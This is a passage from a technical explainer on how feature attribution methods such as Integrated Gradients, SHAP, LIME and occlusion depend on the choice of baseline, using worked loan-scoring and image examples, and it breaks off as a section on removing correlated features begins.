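# Baselines, unrealistic inputs and disagreement in feature attribution: which assumption produces each failure

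## What a feature attribution computes and the choices behind it

A feature attribution assigns each part of a model's input a number for how much it contributed to a single prediction. Developers and auditors use these numbers to find out what a prediction rested on, such as the areas of a retinal scan that led a network to grade a disease as severe, or the entries in a loan application that lowered the score. Dozens of methods exist, and they often return different numbers for the same model and input, usually without any coding error. Depending on the method, someone must choose what to compare the input with, how to remove features, or at which points to query the model. Users often leave these choices to software defaults.

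Suppose a bank scores loan applicants with the model $f(x) = 2x_1 + 3x_2$, where $x_1$ is years in the present job and $x_2$ is yearly income in tens of thousands of dollars. An applicant with one year in the job and an income of 20,000 dollars has $x = (1, 2)$ and a score of 8. The task is to determine which features mattered to this score, and by how much. The answer looks obvious with such a short formula, which makes it a good example for showing how the standard methods work.

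### The standard methods on one loan score

The gradient is the list of partial derivatives $\partial f/\partial x_i$ at the applicant's own values. Each is the rate at which the score changes when feature $i$ changes slightly and the others stay fixed. For the loan model, the gradient is (2, 3). The applicant can use it to find which feature would raise the score most if improved slightly, but it doesn't measure how much each feature contributed to the present score. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) illustrate the difference in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* with a model of capital after ten years, $C = 1.05x_1 + 10x_2$, where an investor has put 100,000 dollars into $x_1$ and 1,000 into $x_2$. The gradient is (1.05, 10), so the next dollar would add more capital if invested in $x_2$. But $x_1$ supplied 105,000 of the final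 115,000 dollars, and $x_2$ only 10,000.

Each of those two contributions is a slope times a value. For any model, the same product is called gradient times input, $x_i \cdot \partial f/\partial x_i$, and for the loan applicant it is (2, 6). Practitioners regularly debug linear models by looking at coefficient times value, and Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, call the product a reasonable starting point for deep networks too. They also show that gradients fail for $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, where $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ is the larger of $z$ and zero. This function rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the slope is zero, so gradient times input is zero, even though $x$ is the only feature and raising it from 0 to 2 changes the output from 0 to 1.

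Occlusion does without slopes. It puts one feature back to its value in a baseline $x'$, the input with which the method compares the explained input, and records the drop:

$$f(x) - f(x_{[x_i = x'_i]}).$$

On images, occlusion usually slides a grey patch over the picture. For the loan model with baseline (0, 0), removing the job years lowers the score from 8 to 6 and removing the income lowers it from 8 to 2, so the attribution is again (2, 6). On the flattening function, occlusion returns 1, which is the result we want. But because it removes features one at a time, it can miss features that matter when either one is enough to produce the output. If a model outputs $\max(x_1, x_2)$ and the input is (1, 1), removing either feature leaves the output at 1, so occlusion gives both of them zero.

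A natural remedy is to remove features in groups. LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced, draws many random subsets of the input's parts, runs the model with only those parts present, and fits a simple linear model $g$ to the results. The fit minimises

$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2 + \Omega(g).$$

Here $z'$ is a string of ones and zeros marking which parts are present, and $z$ is the input built from it. The weight $\pi_x(z) = \exp(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2)$ shrinks as $z$ gets further from $x$ under some distance $D$, and $\sigma$ sets how fast. The term $\Omega$ caps the number of parts with a non-zero coefficient, and the coefficients of $g$ are the attribution. With absent features set to zero, the loan model as a function of $z'$ is exactly $2z'_1 + 6z'_2$, so a fit without a cap recovers (2, 6) under any weighting.

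The Shapley value also averages over groups, with weights from cooperative game theory, where economists use it to divide a joint payoff among players. The features are the players. A coalition $S$ is a set of features treated as present, and $v(S)$ is the model's output when only those are present. The marginal contribution of feature $i$ to $S$ is the change $v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)$. With $d$ features in a set $N$, the Shapley value is

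$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d - |S| - 1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

If features are added one at a time in random order, the fraction is the probability that exactly the members of $S$ are added before $i$. The Shapley value is therefore the average change in the output when feature $i$ is added, taken over all orders. The loan case has two orders. If job years are added first, the score goes from 0 to 2, and income then raises it to 8. If income is added first, the score goes from 0 to 6, and job years then raise it to 8. Each feature adds the same amount in both orders, so the Shapley values are 2 for job years and 6 for income. For $\max(x_1, x_2)$ at (1, 1), whichever feature is added first raises the output by 1 and the other adds nothing, so each has a Shapley value of one half.

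Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built the widely used SHAP methods on this formula. They proved that LIME's regression returns the Shapley values exactly if one drops the penalty $\Omega$ and weights a mask that keeps $k$ of $M$ features by $(M-1)/\bigl[\binom{M}{k}\,k\,(M-k)\bigr]$. With four features, a mask that keeps one or three of them gets weight 1/4 and a mask that keeps two gets 1/8. Nearly empty inputs therefore get the same weight as nearly complete ones, whereas LIME's own kernel gives more weight to inputs close to the original. They also proved that only the Shapley values satisfy three properties they consider desirable. This uniqueness result holds only once someone has decided how to represent a missing feature, and the theorem does not determine that choice.

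Integrated Gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues propose, goes back to slopes and gets past the flat region by measuring them along a whole path. The path is the straight line from the baseline $x'$ to the input $x$:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha.$$

The attribution to feature $i$ is the change in that feature from baseline to input, times the model's average slope with respect to it along the path. For the flattening function with baseline 0 and input 2, the slope is 1 for half of the path and 0 for the rest, so the attribution is $2 \times \tfrac12 = 1$. The loan model has slopes 2 and 3 everywhere, so its attributions are again (2, 6).

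DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation belong to another group of methods, which use the network's internal structure. They start with a quantity at the output and pass it back layer by layer to the input, dividing it at each unit according to a rule. Ancona and colleagues showed that a common form of each is equivalent to a gradient calculation with a modified slope at every nonlinearity. Because the division depends on the network's structure, Sundararajan and colleagues could construct two networks that compute the same function but receive different attributions from these methods.

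### Completeness

Shapley values and Integrated Gradients share a property that the plain gradient lacks. An attribution is complete if its entries add up to the model's output at the input minus its output at the baseline:

$$\sum_i \phi_i = f(x) - f(x').$$

In the loan case, the attributions add up to the difference between the model's output at the input and its output at the baseline, $2 + 6 = 8 - 0$. This property has several names, including summation to delta, efficiency and local accuracy. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) uses a distribution of inputs as the baseline, so the attributions add up to $f(x)$ minus the model's average output over that distribution.

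Shapley values sum to the full change from no features to all of them because, in any one order of arrival, each step begins at the value where the previous step ended. The steps in each order therefore sum to the full change, and averaging over orders keeps that sum. For Integrated Gradients, the sum follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. Along the straight line from $x'$ to $x$, the output changes at the rate $\sum_i (x_i - x'_i)\,\partial f/\partial x_i$, and integrating this rate gives $f(x) - f(x')$.

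Completeness puts attributions in the units of the model's output. According to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023), it gives meaning to an attribution's size and sign. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) similarly explains that each entry accounts for part of the change in output and that the entries together account for all of it. Sundararajan and colleagues think completeness is most useful when people use the score itself as a number, as with an insurance premium, and less useful when only the top label matters. Occlusion does not guarantee completeness. On $\max(x_1, x_2)$, its entries sum to 0 even though the output changed by 1.

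However, this property fixes only the total, not how the method divides it among the features. It also holds for every baseline, so a correct sum is not evidence that the baseline was a good choice.

### Why the methods agree on the loan model, and what breaks the agreement

With a zero baseline, gradient times input, occlusion and Integrated Gradients all give the feature's value times a slope, but they measure the slope in different places. Gradient times input uses the slope at the input itself. Occlusion, as Ancona and colleagues point out, amounts to using the average slope as feature $i$ alone moves from zero to its final value. Integrated Gradients uses the average slope as all features move from zero to their final values together. The Shapley value also fits this pattern if absent features are set to zero, because each marginal contribution comes from moving one feature, as in occlusion,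 but with different sets of other features present. A linear model has the same slope everywhere, so all four methods agree. Ancona and colleagues prove more generally that the methods they compare, which do not include the Shapley value, are equivalent when the model is linear.

This no longer holds when the model is nonlinear. Sundararajan and colleagues compare Integrated Gradients with the Shapley value on $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at the input (1, 3). The table adds the other methods and the loan model, with (0, 0) as the baseline wherever a method needs one.

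| Method | $2x_1 + 3x_2$ at (1, 2) | $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at (1, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (2, 3) | (1, 0) |
| Gradient times input | (2, 6) | (1, 0) |
| Occlusion | (2, 6) | (1, 1) |
| Integrated Gradients | (2, 6) | (1, 0) |
| Shapley value | (2, 6) | (1/2, 1/2) |

On the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 3), $x_1$ is the smaller feature and alone sets the minimum, so Integrated Gradients gives it all the credit. In the Shapley calculation, the output stays at 0 until both features are present, so each feature gets the full change in one of the two orders and averages 1/2. Removing either feature takes the output to 0, so occlusion credits both in full, for a total of 2. Every line of the table is correct. Sundararajan and colleagues, who proposed Integrated Gradients, call the preference between (1, 0) and (1/2, 1/2) "somewhat subjective".

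Even in a linear model, the methods no longer agree under a different baseline. Suppose the bank compares the applicant with its average customer, who has three years in the job and an income of 30,000 dollars, so that $x' = (3, 3)$ and $f(x') = 15$. Occlusion, Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value now all return (−4, −3), which sums to $8 - 15$. Both entries have changed sign, and the entry for job years is now the larger in magnitude, instead of the one for income. Gradient times input doesn't use a baseline, so it still returns (2, 6).

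Correlated features also make attributions disagree. Suppose that among the bank's customers, every two extra years in the job come with exactly 10,000 dollars more income, so either feature determines the other. A Shapley calculation then splits the same total as (−3.5, −3.5) if it fills an absent feature with values likely given the features kept (conditional removal), but still as (−4, −3) if it ignores the link between them (marginal removal).

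### Six choices behind every attribution

Two papers attempt to list what a person must specify before an attribution has a definite meaning. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, describe 26 existing methods by three choices: how the method removes features, which behaviour of the model it analyses, and how it summarises each feature's influence. These choices are independent, and by combining them freely Covert and colleagues produced more than 60 new methods. This suggests that many of the named methods are just some of the possible combinations, and that users have no special reason to prefer them. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, also include methods that remove nothing. They sort the field into Shapley, path-based, gradient and backpropagation, and perturbation methods, plus CAM, a family of heatmap techniques for image networks.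 They compare these by five objects: the value function $v$, the reference (their word for the baseline), the path, the distribution of perturbed inputs, and the rule for propagating a network's score back to the input.

For someone producing or checking an attribution, six questions cover most of this. Two of them, the unit and the budget, are outside the main lists of both schemes. The answer to a question may be "none", as it is for the baseline in the plain gradient.

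1. Which output does the attribution explain? It may be a class probability, the raw score before the network converts it to a probability, or the model's error on a labelled example. Whoever picks one assumes that it is the quantity behind the decision under discussion. The scale alone can change the picture: a raw score that rises from 4 to 8 moves a logistic model's probability only from 0.982 to 0.9997, so an attribution has four units to divide on one scale and less than 0.02 on the other.

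2. What counts as one feature? For an image it could be a pixel, a square patch or a superpixel, which is a connected region of similar pixels; for text, a token or a word. The assumption is that these pieces can sensibly come and go one at a time, and that the model's behaviour depends on their presence. Ribeiro and colleagues give a case where it does not: if a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", no list of present and absent superpixels can explain it. Size has an effect too. When Ancona and colleagues occluded one image with grey patches of several sizes, the map concentrated on the main subject only with the bigger ones.

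3. What is the baseline? Sundararajan and colleagues use a black image for vision models and an all-zero embedding for text, and advise checking that the model's score there is close to zero. Any such choice assumes that the baseline stands for the absence of whatever the user is asking about. The bank's average customer and its empty application form are both defensible, and they gave opposite signs.

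4. What is the removal rule, that is, how does the method fill in features it treats as absent? Covert and colleagues found methods that insert zeros, blur the region, draw replacement values from data, generate them with a second model, or train a separate model for each subset of features. All of them assume that the resulting output is a fair stand-in for what the model would say without the feature. Sundararajan and colleagues suspected early on that this could go wrong for Shapley calculations, because some mixtures of input and baseline may look like nothing in the training data.

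5. Which path or weighting combines the queries? Occlusion puts all its weight on inputs with one feature missing. LIME assumes that inputs near the original are the most informative, and the Shapley value that every order of arrival deserves an equal say. Integrated Gradients assumes that all features should leave the baseline together and at proportional speed. Sundararajan and colleagues defend the straight line on the ground that, among methods using a single path, only this one always treats interchangeable features alike.

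6. How large is the estimation budget? Exact Shapley values need the model's output on all $2^d$ subsets, which is 1,024 for ten features and hopeless for the pixels of an image, so most software samples. Ribeiro and colleagues used 5,000 samples in an example with random forests. For Integrated Gradients, Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points on the line usually bring the integral within 5%, though a translation network needed 100 to 1,000. Any finite budget assumes that the remaining error is small next to the differences between features.

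Completeness provides a direct check on whether Integrated Gradients evaluates the gradient at enough points. For the flattening function with baseline 0 and input 2, the exact answer is 1. One evaluation at the end of the line gives 0, the same as gradient times input. Five evenly spaced points give 0.8, and 25 give 0.96. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend always comparing the sum of the attributions with $f(x) - f(x')$ and adding points until the two roughly match.

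## Choosing the baseline

The plain gradient needs no baseline. Researchers introduced baselines because the gradient is uninformative wherever a model's output has levelled off, a condition known as saturation. The function $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$ in the previous section is an extreme case, since its slope falls to exactly zero. Most networks level off more gradually, as $f(x) = 1 - e^{-5x}$ does. Its output is 0 at $x = 0$, 0.918 at $x = 0.5$ and 0.993 at $x = 1$, where the gradient is only $5e^{-5}$, or 0.034. Anyone who reads that gradient as importance will conclude that $x$ hardly matters, even though raising $x$ from 0 to 1 produced the entire output.

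Gradients of a classifier's predicted probability tend to be smallest for its most confident predictions, because the probability saturates near 0 and 1. If a logistic model outputs the probability $p$, the slope of $p$ with respect to the raw score is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 when $p$ is 0.5 and 0.0099 when $p$ is 0.99.

With a baseline, the user measures a difference in output instead of a slope. Integrated Gradients with baseline 0 averages the slope of $1 - e^{-5x}$ over the whole interval and gives $x$ the full difference of 0.993, while gradient times input gives it 0.034. Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, point out that gradient times input is a first-order estimate of $f(x) - f(0)$, so it too has a baseline of zero, though the user never chose it. In this example, the estimate recovers about 3% of the difference. Higgs and colleagues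 add that choosing a propagation rule in layer-wise relevance propagation also implicitly chooses a separate reference for each neuron.

A baseline only helps with saturation if it lies outside the flat region. With $x' = 0.8$, the output at the baseline is 0.982, so Integrated Gradients gives $x$ an attribution of just 0.012. That number is correct, because the output barely changes as $x$ goes from 0.8 to 1. But it would mislead a user who wanted to know whether the model relies on $x$ at all.

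### What a baseline stands for

Users usually want to know what a feature's presence contributed, so they treat the baseline as the feature's absence or as a neutral input. The idea comes from the economics of cost sharing. Schut, van Liere and van Leeuwen (2026) note in *Monte Carlo Multi-Feature Baseline Shapley (MMBS)* that zero demand is guaranteed to cost zero in the original cost-sharing problem. Most model inputs have no such natural zero. A black pixel still has a colour, and an income of zero is a very low income rather than a missing one.

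Sundararajan and colleagues advise checking that the model's score at the baseline is close to zero. Many baselines pass this check, so it doesn't settle the choice. An image classifier's probabilities add up to one, so no image can score zero for every class. But with the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, almost any featureless image scores close to zero for the class being explained. Schut and colleagues tested black, white, zero, noise and blurred baselines on a photograph of a toucan, using ResNet50, a widely used image network. The probability of "toucan" was below 0.5% at all five baselines, but the attribution maps all looked different.

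A second loan model shows what the choice does. Suppose a bank computes

$$f = 0.02 \cdot \text{income} - 0.5 \cdot \text{debt ratio},$$

with income in thousands of dollars. An applicant with an income of 50 and a debt ratio of 0.4 scores 0.80. Because the model is linear, each attribution is just the coefficient times the difference from the baseline.

| Baseline (income, debt ratio) | Score at baseline | Income | Debt ratio | Total |
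|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population mean (40, 0.5) | 0.55 | +0.20 | +0.05 | +0.25 |
| Average approved applicant (65, 0.3) | 1.15 | −0.30 | −0.05 | −0.35 |
| All zeros (0, 0) | 0.00 | +1.00 | −0.20 | +0.80 |

The population mean is the right baseline for explaining why this applicant scored above average. The explanation is that she earns more than most people and owes less. The approved applicants are the right baseline for explaining why she scored below the people who got loans. Both answers are correct, but if the bank refused her and sent her the first row as its explanation, she would learn that both features had helped her. The zero baseline compares her with someone who has no income and no debts, which is probably not the comparison she or the bank had in mind. It also counts her debts against her, although they are lower than average.

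### A baseline of zero depends on the units

Let $f(x) = 2x$, and suppose a colleague records the same feature as $z = x + 3$ and adjusts the model to $g(z) = 2(z - 3)$. The two models return the same output for every case, and at $x = 1$ ($z = 4$) both return 2. With a baseline of zero on each scale, Integrated Gradients attributes 2 to the feature in the first model and 8 in the second. Completeness holds in both, because $f(1) - f(0) = 2 - 0 = 2$ and $g(4) - g(0) = 2 - (-6) = 8$, so checking it does not reveal the discrepancy.

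Kindermans and colleagues proposed this test in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods* (2017). It requires an attribution to stay the same when the input shifts by a constant and the model is adjusted to compensate. Integrated Gradients passes if the baseline shifts with the data. Here the baseline moves from 0 to 3, and the attribution is still $2 \times (4 - 3) = 2$.

Schut and colleagues prove a more general version of this. If a feature is rescaled or shifted, and the input, baseline and model are all transformed to match, the attributions do not change. The proof covers Integrated Gradients, the Shapley value with a single baseline, and a family of methods between the two. The fault that the shift test exposes therefore comes from leaving the baseline at zero whatever the units. Zero degrees Celsius is the freezing point of water, but zero degrees Fahrenheit is about 18 Celsius degrees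 colder. Gradient times input also gives 2 and 8, but users cannot fix this by moving the baseline, because the method has no baseline setting.

The change of units often happens in preprocessing, where many pipelines standardise each feature by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Higgs and colleagues observe that zero then represents the average state, whereas in raw units it may be a state that the system never visits. For image networks, Schut and colleagues list "black" and "zero" as separate baselines because their networks take normalised pixels, for which zero is roughly the average colour of the training images and black is negative.

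### The usual baselines and how each fails

A small edge detector shows some of these failures. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be the brightness of two neighbouring pixels, from 0 for black to 1 for white, and let $f = x_1(1 - x_2)$. The output reaches its maximum of 1 when the first pixel is white and the second is black. For this input, (1, 0), Integrated Gradients returns the following attributions.

| Baseline | Output at baseline | Bright pixel | Dark pixel |
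|---|---|---|---|
| Black (0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| White (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Grey (0.5, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| Average of the black and white results | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The detector needs both pixels, but with a black baseline the dark pixel gets no attribution. This is because Integrated Gradients multiplies the average slope by $x_i - x'_i$, which is zero for any pixel that already has the baseline's value. In a photograph of a black cat, the darkest parts of the cat would get no attribution, however strongly the network relies on them. Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee drew attention to this problem in 2020 in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*. Schut and colleagues prove that single-baseline Shapley values also give zero to every feature that equals its baseline value.

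**A zero or black baseline** needs only one run, involves no randomness and makes results comparable with much of the published work. It suits images where black is empty background, such as handwritten digits drawn in white. It fails when dark areas carry evidence, and a white baseline fails in the same way for bright areas. Averaging the results from both baselines, as the image method XRAI did in its original publication, gives the edge detector a sensible (0.5, 0.5).

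**The mean** of the training data suits tables and measurements, where comparison with the average is natural. Features near their average value then receive little attribution, and whether this is a fault depends on the subject. Higgs and colleagues consider it right for weather variables, because near-average conditions provide little information for a forecast. The argument is much weaker for a pixel of average colour.

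The mean has two further problems. It may not resemble any real case; the average of a thousand photographs, for example, is a brownish haze. And in a nonlinear model, the output at the mean input differs from the mean output. *A Canonical Background Distribution for Shapley Attribution* (Hentschel, 2026) gives the example $f = (x_1 - 1)^2 + x_2$, where both features are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The model's average output is 2, but its output at the mean input (0, 0) is 1. A user who wants to explain why a prediction differs from the average prediction, but uses the mean input as the baseline, will instead explain why it differs from the output at the mean input, and more data will not correct this.

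**A blurred copy** of the image keeps its colours and rough layout but removes the detail, so it suits questions about what the detail contributed. The attributions miss any contribution from uniform regions, such as clear sky, because blurring leaves them unchanged. This baseline also fails when the blurred image still contains the evidence the network uses. A network that recognises lemons by their colour may remain confident after the blur, and the attributions then divide up only the small change in its output.

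**Noise.** With a baseline of random colours, almost every pixel differs from its baseline value, and no single colour is treated differently from the rest. But a new sample of noise gives a different map. Noise is also unlike anything in the training data, so the network's output on it may only reflect how the network happens to behave on unrealistic inputs.

**Training samples.** Expected Gradients, a method that Erion and colleagues published in 2021, computes Integrated Gradients against many baselines drawn at random from the training set $D$ and averages the results:

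$$\mathrm{EG}_i(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D}\bigl[\mathrm{IG}_i(x; x')\bigr].$$

Each baseline drawn from the data is a real case, and a feature's contribution is hidden only if its value equals the baseline value in nearly all of the draws. SHAP software does much the same for Shapley values when the user supplies a sample of data as the background.

Averaging over baselines can hide a feature's effect, though. In the second loan model, an applicant with an income of 50 gets +0.60 for income against someone who earns 20, and −0.60 against someone who earns 80. The average is zero, the same as for a feature with no effect on the score. Checking the spread over baselines as well as the average distinguishes the two cases.

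The background sample also adds random error. Hentschel measured this error for Shapley values on a network that classifies small images of handwritten digits. He redrew the 100 background images 1,000 times and kept everything else fixed. The attributions typically changed by about 10% of their usual size, and two draws agreed on about 92% of the ten most important pixels. This error is tolerable for a general impression of the image, but too large if a decision depends on which of two features with similar attributions ranks higher.

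The user can also choose a group of cases to compare the input with, such as the approved applicants. Higgs and colleagues describe a climate study by Mamalakis and colleagues (2023) that shows how much this choice changes the attributions. In that study, a network predicted the global mean temperature from a map of one year's temperatures.

- With a baseline of 0°C everywhere, the user is asking why the network predicted 15.4°C rather than 0°C. The attributions covered the tropics and subtropics broadly, in line with the physics of sunlight and the greenhouse effect.
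- With the average map of 1850–1880, the user is asking what made 2022 warmer than the pre-industrial period, and the attributions highlighted land and the mid-latitude oceans.
- With a map for 2025, the question is what made 2022 cooler by 0.3°C, and the attributions were small everywhere.

Mamalakis and colleagues found that Integrated Gradients and a SHAP method gave almost identical results when they used the same baseline, so the baseline mattered far more than the method in this case. This will not hold for every model, and $\min(x_1, x_2)$ in the previous section is a counterexample.

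A comparison group is the best choice when the user has a definite contrast in mind, but someone can pick the group to get a convenient answer. The bank could truthfully explain every refusal by comparing the applicant with people who scored even lower, which would make every feature of most applicants look favourable.

### How much the baseline changes measured quality

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how the baseline affects three methods on 500 ImageNet images with the network ResNet18 in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*. Integrated Gradients follows a straight line from the baseline to the image, and the other two methods follow different paths. Guided Integrated Gradients first changes the pixels with the smallest gradients, to avoid regions where the gradient is erratic. Spectral Integrated Gradients, which they propose, introduces the image's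 large structures before its fine detail.

The score is the difference between the results of two tests, and higher is better. One test inserts the highest-ranked pixels and tracks how quickly the network's confidence rises, and the other deletes them and tracks how quickly it falls.

| Method | Zero | Mean | Blurred | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.156 | 0.272 | 0.304 | 0.147 |
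| Guided Integrated Gradients | 0.254 | 0.332 | 0.288 | 0.078 |
| Spectral Integrated Gradients | 0.345 | 0.325 | 0.314 | 0.032 |

Integrated Gradients nearly doubles its score when the blurred image replaces the zero image. Kim and colleagues conclude that it is highly sensitive to the baseline and that their own method is robust. However, the table also shows that the new method's lead over Integrated Gradients falls from 0.189 with a zero baseline to 0.010 with a blurred one, so most of the new path's apparent advantage disappears when the older method gets a better baseline. With the mean baseline, Guided Integrated Gradients scores slightly higher than both. When a paper compares a new method with Integrated Gradients at its default baseline, the measured advantage may therefore come from the weak default.

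Each of the three methods also does best with a different baseline, so the table shows no general winner. It is unclear what the zero baseline was, because Kim and colleagues describe it both as a black image and as a zero tensor, which are the same only if the pixels have not been normalised. The largest reservation is that the score uses its own fill value to replace deleted pixels, so part of the gain from a blurred baseline could come from the baseline matching that fill value.

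Schut and colleagues show that a match between the baseline and the color used to fill deleted pixels can reverse a ranking. They ran a deletion test on ResNet50 with about 1,000 images, comparing five baselines for Integrated Gradients. The black baseline did best when the test filled deleted pixels with black and worst when it filled them with white. Users therefore can't choose a baseline from this kind of benchmark unless they already have a reason to prefer one fill color.

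### Is baseline dependence a defect?

Researchers disagree about whether it is a problem that attributions depend on the baseline. Kindermans and colleagues treated a change under a shift of units as a sign of unreliability, and Kim and colleagues count a small range as a point in favour of their method. Schut and colleagues are also uneasy about single baselines, and suggest that a distribution may capture neutrality better. Higgs and colleagues take nearly the opposite view, arguing that any division of a prediction into contributions is relative to some reference, and that an explicit baseline has the advantage of making the question clear. Hentschel likewise writes that a new background changes the comparison but not the algorithm.

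Completeness gives the second camp a strong argument. Whenever $f(x')$ changes, the total changes with it, so at least one attribution has to change too. For the loan applicant the total went from +0.25 to −0.35. A method that returned the same numbers against both baselines would be wrong about at least one of them. Complete insensitivity to the baseline is therefore not something to wish for. (The range that Kim and colleagues report is compatible with this, because it describes how much a quality score varies, and two very different maps can have the same score.)

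But this defence works only if someone has asked the contrastive question. A loan officer can explain the difference between "why above average?" and "why below the people we approved?", and may want either answered. The user who asked which parts of the photograph made the network say "toucan" did not ask for a comparison with a black or white rectangle, but the two baselines produced different attributions. This variation is arbitrary, much like variation between random seeds, and should count as uncertainty in the result.

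How to interpret the disagreement depends mostly on whether the user can state the contrast in words before seeing any attributions. If the user can, different baselines should give different numbers. Otherwise, only the features that keep their sign and approximate rank under all reasonable baselines deserve much confidence. The shift test, however, changes only the units and leaves the question the same, so if the numbers change, whoever left the baseline at zero made an error.

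### Hentschel's proposal: let the question fix the background

Hentschel turns the contrastive view into a recipe for Shapley values. He objects that people usually choose the background for convenience, as the whole training set, a random part of it or a few cluster centres. He proposes to start from the output named in the question. If the user wants to know why the model returned $f(x)$ instead of its typical prediction, the reference level is the average output, $f_0 = \mathbb{E}[f(X)]$. The background then consists of real cases for which the model already predicts about that much:

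$$Q_N = P\bigl(X \mid f(X) = f_0\bigr).$$

In the second loan model, $f_0$ is 0.55, and customers at (40, 0.5), (45, 0.7) and (35, 0.3) all score exactly that. Because such different customers can have the same score, no single one represents all the ways of being typical, so Hentschel uses a distribution instead of a point.

To build the background, the user runs the model on the training data and keeps a fixed number of cases, say 100, whose predictions are closest to $f_0$. The procedure then shifts this window up or down slightly until the average prediction inside it is as close to $f_0$ as possible. The user can pass this background to existing SHAP software unchanged, and the attributions add up to $f(x) - f_0$, apart from a small gap that Hentschel says users should report. For a classifier with many classes, he applies the same procedure to the whole list of scores and uses one background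 for all classes, because separate backgrounds would give inconsistent explanations.

The same construction works for other reference levels, which may be its most useful feature. Suppose the bank approves every score of 0.90 or more. The refused applicant scored 0.80, so she missed by 0.10. A comparison with the average approved applicant explains a gap of 0.35, most of which she didn't need to close. A background of past applicants who scored about 0.90 explains only the 0.10 she missed by. If those borderline applicants average an income of 55 and a debt ratio of 0.4, the whole shortfall comes from income. Izzo and colleagues (2021) had already constructed a single artificial point on the decision boundary, and Albini and colleagues (2022) had generated artificial cases close to it. Hentschel instead takes real cases from the data, which requires no model of what realistic inputs look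 like.

His digit experiment measured the distance between the network's average output over each background and its average output over the training data. The distance was 2.13 for a black image, 0.83 for the mean image, 0.27 for 100 random training images and 0.16 for the 100 images that his procedure selected. The first two results give reason for caution about black and mean images, which are common defaults. The last is weaker evidence because the procedure selects images to make this distance small. The experiment did not test whether the resulting attributions describe the network any better.

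The proposal's background may also not be the only natural one for its own question. The full training set has the same average prediction $f_0$, so it gives the same total to explain, but it can divide that total differently. In Hentschel's example $f = (x_1 - 1)^2 + x_2$, a case at (0, 0) has an output of 1 and a total to explain of −1. Against the full population, $x_1$ gets −1 and $x_2$, which is exactly at its average, gets 0. Against Hentschel's background, $x_1$ gets about −0.44 and $x_2$ about −0.56, because the cases with typical predictions have higher values of $x_2$ than the population does. Hentschel regards this as structure that the full population averages away, but someone who asks why a case scored lower than people in general could reasonably prefer (−1, 0). The principle that the question should determine the background is convincing, but the user still has to choose what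 "typical" means.

The background depends on the fitted model, so two models trained on the same data get different backgrounds, and comparing their attributions mixes differences between the models with differences between the baselines. Repeated runs agree perfectly because the procedure involves no random draw. This agreement shouldn't count as evidence of precision, since another training sample or a refitted model would give a different background, as Hentschel acknowledges.

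### A procedure for choosing and testing a baseline

1. Write down the question in the form "why this output rather than that one?" before computing anything. For the refused applicant it could be "why 0.80 rather than the 0.90 needed for approval?" If no such sentence comes to mind, treat the choice of baseline as a source of uncertainty and plan to use several.

2. Find inputs that match the second half of the sentence. Real cases are preferable to constructed ones, and a group is preferable to its average if the model is nonlinear. For images without a natural contrast, begin with training samples, or with black and white together.

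3. Convert the baseline back into raw units and look at it. This catches the zero that turns out to be an average colour, or an income of zero dollars.

4. Run the model on the baseline and record the output. For a group, record the average and the spread. If the question was about a score of 0.90 and the group averages 1.15, the attributions will explain the wrong gap.

5. List the features whose values equal the baseline, or nearly do. Their attributions will be close to zero whatever the model does with them, so a low value is no evidence that the model ignores them. Repeat the calculation with a baseline that differs on those features.

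6. Check completeness. Hentschel found that the default sparsity penalty in KernelSHAP, the general-purpose SHAP estimator, breaks the consistency of attributions across classes, and that switching it off restores it.

7. Shift one input by a constant, adjust the model to compensate, and move the baseline by the same amount. The attributions should not change. If they do, some part of the software has a baseline of its own.

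8. Vary the baseline without changing the question. Redraw the background sample, or replace the black image with white and noise if the question was only which parts of the picture mattered. Note which features keep their sign and rank. When the variation comes from sampling, four times as many background cases will roughly halve it.

9. Keep baselines that belong to different questions apart. The averages of the first two rows in the loan table are −0.05 for income and 0 for the debt ratio, which answer neither question.

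10. Publish the baseline with the attribution, as Higgs and colleagues recommend, along with the model's output there and the sentence from the first step.

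## Choosing how to remove a feature when features are correlated

A background sample supplies values for removed features, but the analyst must still choose which of those values to combine with the features kept. Suppose a Shapley calculation keeps an applicant's 30 years in her job and replaces her age. The analyst can draw the new age from all of the bank's customers, some of whom are 25, or only from those who have also spent about 30 years in their jobs. The first method is marginal removal and the second is conditional removal. The literature often calls them interventional and observational, respectively, and researchers still disagree about which is right.

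### The two rules on a model that reads one feature

Let $S$ be the set of features kept and $\bar S$ the set of absent ones. The two rules define the value function as

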